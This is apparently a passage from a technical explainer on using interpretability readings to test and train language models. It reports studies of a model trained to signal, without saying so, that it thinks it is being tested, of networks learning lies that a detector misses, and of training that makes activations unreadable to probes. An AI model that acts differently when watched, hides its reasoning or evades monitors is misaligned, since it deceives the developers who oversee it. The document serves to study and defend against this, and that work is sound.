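To find out whether existing tools can detect the unstated belief, they needed a model whose belief they already knew. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they think they are being tested. Further training taught it to keep the sign but not mention testing in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it used the sign in 5.0% of answers. This rose to 94.3% when it was told in the instructions that it was being tested, and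 fell to zero when it was told that it wasn't. So the sign depends on what the model has been told about its situation, not just on the form of the question.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it wrote one. They tried ten probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens. The lens averages the effects of the later layers to translate an activation into the words it makes more likely. They built all three kinds of tool on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. The best median AUCs across four sets of prompts were 0.661 for a probe, 0.717 for the lens, and 0.632 for an oracle.

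An AUC of 0.661 means that, given one prompt the model takes for a test and one it doesn't, the probe ranks them correctly about two times in three. This figure overstates the probe's reliability, because it did well on two of the four sets and no better than chance on the others. In one of the sets where it did well, the prompts began with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

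A teacher therefore can't yet rely on these tools to tell whether a learner treats an exam as ordinary use. A learner that thinks it is being tested may behave its best only in the exam, so the distortion starts with the learner, and training that discourages remarks about testing removes the most obvious warning. That training may also have made it harder for the tools to find this model's belief that it was being tested. The model was also an imperfect stand-in for others, since it reacted mainly to questions that looked like school tests and seldom to the harmful requests that the original Qwen had sometimes suspected were tests.

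## Using internal readings to guide a network's training

A developer who reads a network's activations and uses them to decide how to train it is doing roughly what the omniscient teacher does with a linear learner. The two jobs correspond as follows:

| | Linear learner | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The parameters w* | Behaviour the developer can describe or illustrate, such as not flattering users |
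| Reading | The parameters w | Scores for a few properties, from probes and similar tools |
| Choice rule | Show the example that brings w closest to w* | Train on whatever seems to push the scores the right way |
| Stopping rule | w is close enough to w* | The scores, or exam results, pass a threshold |

Unlike the teacher in iterative machine teaching, the developer doesn't have the target weights w*, since anyone who had them could copy them into the network without training it. A probe can supply a direction, such as towards less flattery, but not the distance to the target, so the developer can't calculate whether a step will overshoot.

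The reading also covers only a few properties. Suppose the target is again (2, 1) and the learner is at (0, 1), but the teacher can read only the second parameter. The teacher finds no error and stops, although the learner is still at a squared distance of 4 from the target. In the same way, a developer who relies on these readings will miss errors in any property they have no probe for.

Training can change how a network represents a property. Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that the accuracy of probes fitted at one point in training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, although the information they had been reading was still fully recoverable.

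A developer can use a reading to choose the training data, to alter the network's activations during training, or to help compute the loss or reward. Training directly favours a network that gives the desired reading, even if that reading is false, when the reading is part of the loss or reward, but hardly does so when the reading only helps to choose data.

### Choosing the data

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding one requires only a written description of the trait. As with the simplest probe, the persona vector v is the average activation when the network shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't.

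To predict what a training example will do, the developer compares its answer y with the answer y′ that the network itself gives to the same prompt x. If a(x, y) is the activation for an answer, the score is

⟨v, a(x, y) − a(x, y′)⟩

This is the projection difference, a rough counterpart of the usefulness term in the omniscient teacher's rule. Suppose a training answer scores 2.0 along v and the network's own answer scores 1.8. The difference is only 0.2, so training on that answer should change the network little. If another training answer scores 1.4 and the network's own answer scores 0.2, the difference is 1.2, so training on it is more likely to strengthen the trait.

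#### What the shortcut leaves out

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive the projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how a network would change if one training example counted slightly more. Their full method calculates an example's influence on the activation along v. They reduce this to the projection difference by treating the loss as equally curved in every direction, assuming that a change in the activation on one text carries over unchanged to others, and replacing the loss gradient with the difference between the two answers' activations.

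The assumption about other texts is strong, because even a linear learner's answers don't change on inputs at right angles to the lesson.

The shortcuts save a lot of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with the full method, 142 with the projection difference, and 57 with a "vector filter", which leaves out the network's own answer. In the example above, the vector filter would rank the two training answers in the wrong order.

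Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: misaligned opinions, harmful medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to mathematics problems. Training on such narrow material can make a network misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. For each method, the researchers removed the examples it ranked worst, retrained the network and had a language model rate how "evil" the network's answers were.

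The full method worked best on all four datasets. The shortcuts did well on opinions and medical advice, which are close to the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes missed all the harmful mathematics examples. This fits the derivation, because a change is least likely to carry over unchanged between very different texts.

On ordinary data, the method that needed the least computation did best. Training Qwen2-7B on a public collection of human-written conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score of 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Part of the improvement in safety may come from training on less data, which changes the network less.

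#### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

A developer can also start from a behaviour that has already appeared. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined the preference training of OLMo 2, an open language model. Preference training makes the preferred answer in each pair of answers more likely. After this training, the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. The earlier checkpoint had refused them.

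The researchers found this without looking for it, by clustering test prompts and training pairs with similar changes in activations. They then generated 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. For each prompt, they ran the new, harmful answer and a harmless one through the earlier checkpoint, and they averaged the differences in activations to get a direction for the behaviour. They tested this direction by adding it to the earlier checkpoint's activations. Compliance rose from 0% to 29% on harmful requests with an added instruction, and hardly changed on those without one.

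Xiao and Aranguri next subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's in each of the 378,341 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the difference matched the behaviour's direction. Many of the top pairs were mislabeled, with compliance preferred over refusal. They removed the top 30,000 pairs or switched their labels, then repeated the preference training. Before these changes, the harmful response rate was 7.63%.

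| How they chose the 30,000 pairs | Rate after removing them | Rate after switching labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By loss gradients | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By a language model's toxicity ratings | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| By activations | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing random pairs barely helped, so most of the 63% reduction from removal came from choosing the right pairs. Switching random labels helped noticeably, so the reading accounts for only part of the 78% reduction from switching. Switching also lowered scores on school mathematics from 72.5% to between 68% and 69%, regardless of how the pairs were chosen, while removal caused no such drop.

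Ranking by activations cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the language model. But gradients and the language model did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, and the study covers one behaviour in one family of models.

#### Reading the data with another network

The reading can come from a network other than the one being trained. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) read a separate language model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a few active features at a time. They rank the features by their activations across a dataset, then choose 100 examples that express the top features and differ from one another.

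Training Qwen 3 8B on these 100 examples beat training it on the full Alpaca instruction dataset by 1.59 percentage points on a combined score. The full dataset still gave better results on one of the score's two components, a set of standard benchmarks. The same reading can be used for many learners this way, but it describes the data and not the learner's state, so this teacher is non-adaptive.

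*H-MSAE* (2026) also chooses examples to cover many features, but it warns that elaborate selection methods don't always beat random choice on larger datasets, so a developer should always train a comparison network on a random subset of the same size.

#### How data choice can mislead

When the reading is used only to choose training data, the loss does not reward the network for changing its score or hiding a trait from the probe. This is the main advantage of this use over the other two.

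The harmful examples that remain after filtering are mostly ones the reader missed, so the same reader is a poor test of whether the filtering worked. Keeping the best-scoring of 20 networks trained on differently filtered data also selects for networks that look right, even though no single training run selects for this.

### Altering activations during training

A developer can keep a network from learning a trait by adding the trait's persona vector to the activations during training. Suppose the network's activation along this vector is 0, but the training answers fit best when it is 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the activation reaches 3. If the developer adds 3 during training, the answers already fit, so training doesn't change the weights to raise the activation. When the developer stops adding 3, the activation returns to 0.

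This makes good use of the mechanism behind a false report. The network trains as though it already had the trait, so training doesn't instil it. The amount added matters. If fitting the data takes 3 units of the trait, adding 2 would leave the weights to learn the remaining 1, while adding 4 would teach them −1.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, another method from 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations during training. If u is a unit vector in the concept's direction, the training program replaces the activation h with h − ⟨u, h⟩u. With u = (1, 0), for example, (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The network then has to fit the data without using that direction.

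This is most promising when the data allow more than one lesson and the developer wants to block one of them. If a network can't fit the data without the concept, training favours a network that represents the concept in some other way. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, lists both methods among its influences. It warns, however, that a related method, removing a concept's direction from the gradient, eventually fails for this reason.

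Steering is therefore more likely than data choice to make the reading unreliable. Training rewards any way of fitting the data that avoids u, even though it doesn't reward a low score along u itself. A low score along u after training is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone.

### Putting the reading in the loss or reward

The most direct method is to penalise the network whenever a probe detects an unwanted property. Suppose a behaviour depends on the sum of two activations, each now 1, and the probe reads only the first. Training can reduce the probe's score to 0 by moving the first activation to 0 and the second to 2. The sum stays at 2, so the behaviour doesn't change. If the behaviour also helps with the task, training will favour this change over removing the behaviour.

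#### Toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of training Gemma 3 1B against a probe. In preference training, the network generated five answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the ones the probe scored least and most toxic as the preferred and rejected answers. In supervised training on toxic comments, they added the probe's estimate to the loss, so every update included a gradient through the probe.

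Afterwards they tested held-out probes, which they had never used in training, and retrained probes, which they fitted to the finished network.

| Training | Toxic answers | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
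| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of answers were toxic. Preference training with probes reduced that share and kept toxicity easier to detect than preference training with a text classifier did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training with probes favored keeping the features that separate preferred from rejected answers.

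Supervised training showed no such advantage. The AUC of the probe used in the loss fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but retrained probes did as well as before, so the information was still present but had moved slightly.

The results come from one run of each method, and the toxicity rates are based on 100 prompts. The difference between 38% and 35% is three answers, which could easily be chance. Toxicity is also easy to recognise from the text alone, so the experiment provides little evidence about properties that only a probe can detect.

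#### Lie detectors

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. A truthful answer scored 1 point, and a lie that the detector caught scored −1. A lie that it missed scored 2, because the simulated labelers liked lies they didn't notice.

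With reinforcement learning, where the network tries out its own answers, the trained network lied less when the detector caught more lies. It lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%.

The points show that this network had learned to tell lies that the detector was likely to miss, not just to lie in general. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, an average lie scores 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p points, which exceeds the 1 point for the truth only if p is below a third. The detector caught 57% of lies, so an average lie would score 0.29 points, less than the truth.

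Preference training on fixed pairs gave the network less opportunity to find such lies. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the trained network lied 15% of the time, and the rate stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. In reinforcement learning with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising the penalty for departing from an honest reference model brought the rate of lying towards zero.

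Cundy and Gleave recommend limited exploration, a strong penalty, a separate monitor for auditing, and a detector that catches more than 90% of lies on relevant data. They used one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters. A more capable network might find the detector's gaps sooner. *The Obfuscation Atlas* likewise reports that training against a deception detector on coding tasks can produce either honesty or concealment.

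#### Probes on a frozen copy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own factual errors. One set of probes flags doubtful claims, and the network then keeps, retracts or corrects each one. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward. The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original network, so the network in training has to write something that the frozen copy represents as a good correction, and can't raise its score just by changing its own activations.

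The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original network. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the network making fewer errors in the first place. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate once corrections were inserted into the text. The untrained network with the same monitoring and inserted corrections made about 31% fewer false claims, so training accounts for roughly half of the total reduction.

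The reward probes chose equally good corrections when they ran on the trained network's activations, so training hadn't degraded them. The network also made about as many claims as before without inserted corrections, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. But Gemini 2.5 Pro both labeled the probes' training data and graded the results. If Gemini consistently misjudged certain claims, the probes could have learned the same mistakes without the evaluation revealing them.

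Computing the probes' rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every answer. Savings this large give developers a strong reason to use probes this way.

#### Training a network to be readable

Dingeto also adds a reading to the loss, but does so to encourage the network to keep chosen information available to small linear predictors that train with it. The developer supplies the correct answers for the predictors, such as which of 64 chosen words have recently appeared in the text.

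In a language model of 160 million parameters, new probes could then detect those words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary model. The effect on the model's predictions was too small to distinguish from zero, but with 512 words the predictions clearly got worse.

The targets need careful design. In one version with 512 words, the predictors achieved a low loss by almost always predicting "absent", and new probes could read nothing. This failure was not visible in the training loss, and Dingeto found it only by testing with probes that were not used in training.

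Another version rewarded the network for activations that a reader could reconstruct accurately. This removed information that probes could previously read, because the network could earn the reward by dropping whatever the reader failed to capture. More accurate reconstruction may therefore mean that the activations have become simpler for the reader to reconstruct, not that the network has become more honest.

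Readability didn't extend to words outside the chosen set, and it faded within a few hundred steps once training continued without the predictors. A network may also store information without using it.

### Whether to train on these readings at all

Some people concerned with AI safety want developers to use interpretability only for testing. The main argument, made by a commenter in a LessWrong discussion, is that training on a network's activations leaves no deeper level to check. A developer who trains on the network's behaviour can still check its written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. But a developer who trains on the activations and then finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the network is fine or has become unreadable. The commenter also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody proved that it hides problems, which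 puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

Goodfire wants to use interpretability during training to choose what a network learns from each example. Its example is a text that solves a mathematics problem in pirate slang. Ordinary training teaches both the mathematics and the slang, but a tool that splits the update into features could let the developer keep only the mathematics. Goodfire answers the testing objection by proposing tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, for training, and slower, more flexible ones, such as activation oracles, for the audit.

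*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* replies that choosing among features is safe only if the developer understands all of them, because otherwise training pressure moves to the features that nobody understands. Goodfire acknowledges that the division between tools for training and tools for testing is still hypothetical, and that the tools may share assumptions and therefore blind spots. Defenders in the LessWrong discussion answered that tools can fail separately, so an oracle might still work after linear probes have failed.

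They also disagreed about whether to refit a probe during training and keep training against it. One side feared this would teach the network to be unreadable to any probe of that kind. The other argued that if a new probe can follow one change in the representation, it can probably follow the next. Wehner and Fritz never put a retrained probe back into the loss, so their results don't settle this.

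The objection is strong for probes in the loss or reward. Held-out probes still worked in Wehner and Fritz's experiment, but they were linear probes on the same layer as the training probes, and the property was easy to detect anyway. The objection is much weaker for choosing data, which already offers large improvements without rewarding the network for a good score. A developer should therefore find out how much choosing data can achieve before putting a reading in the reward.

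### Which readings to use and which to hold back

A reading that influences training is no longer independent evidence about the result, so the developer has to decide in advance which readings to use in training.

1. Save a copy of the network before training. Divide the labeled texts for each property into two sets, one for readers that will guide training and one for readers that will audit it.
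2. Use cheap linear directions to guide training. Hold back probes on other layers and at least one different kind of tool, such as an activation oracle. Don't use the held-back tools to choose data, settings or checkpoints.
3. Start with data choice. Rank examples by projection difference, look through the top of the list, and remove bad examples before trying to relabel them. Train a second network with the same number of examples removed at random.
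4. If that isn't enough, alter the activations during training, and test the network after switching the alteration off.
5. Put a reading in the reward only if it catches more than 90% of cases on the kind of text the network will produce. Run it on a frozen copy, avoid gradients through it, and penalise large departures from a trusted model.
6. Check every probe that reads the changing network against newly labeled texts at regular intervals, starting within the first few hundred steps. If a guiding probe has drifted, run the old and new versions of the network on the same texts and fit a linear map, with a constant shift, from the new activations to the old. In Dingeto's tests this restored the probe in all nine cases without new labels. Refit the audit probes from scratch, because a map to the old activations may miss new ways of representing the property, and keep the refitted probes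 out of the loss.
7. Fix the length of training in advance and run the audit at the end, together with tests of behaviour. If the network fails and the developer retrains it, the next audit needs readers that the developer hasn't used before.
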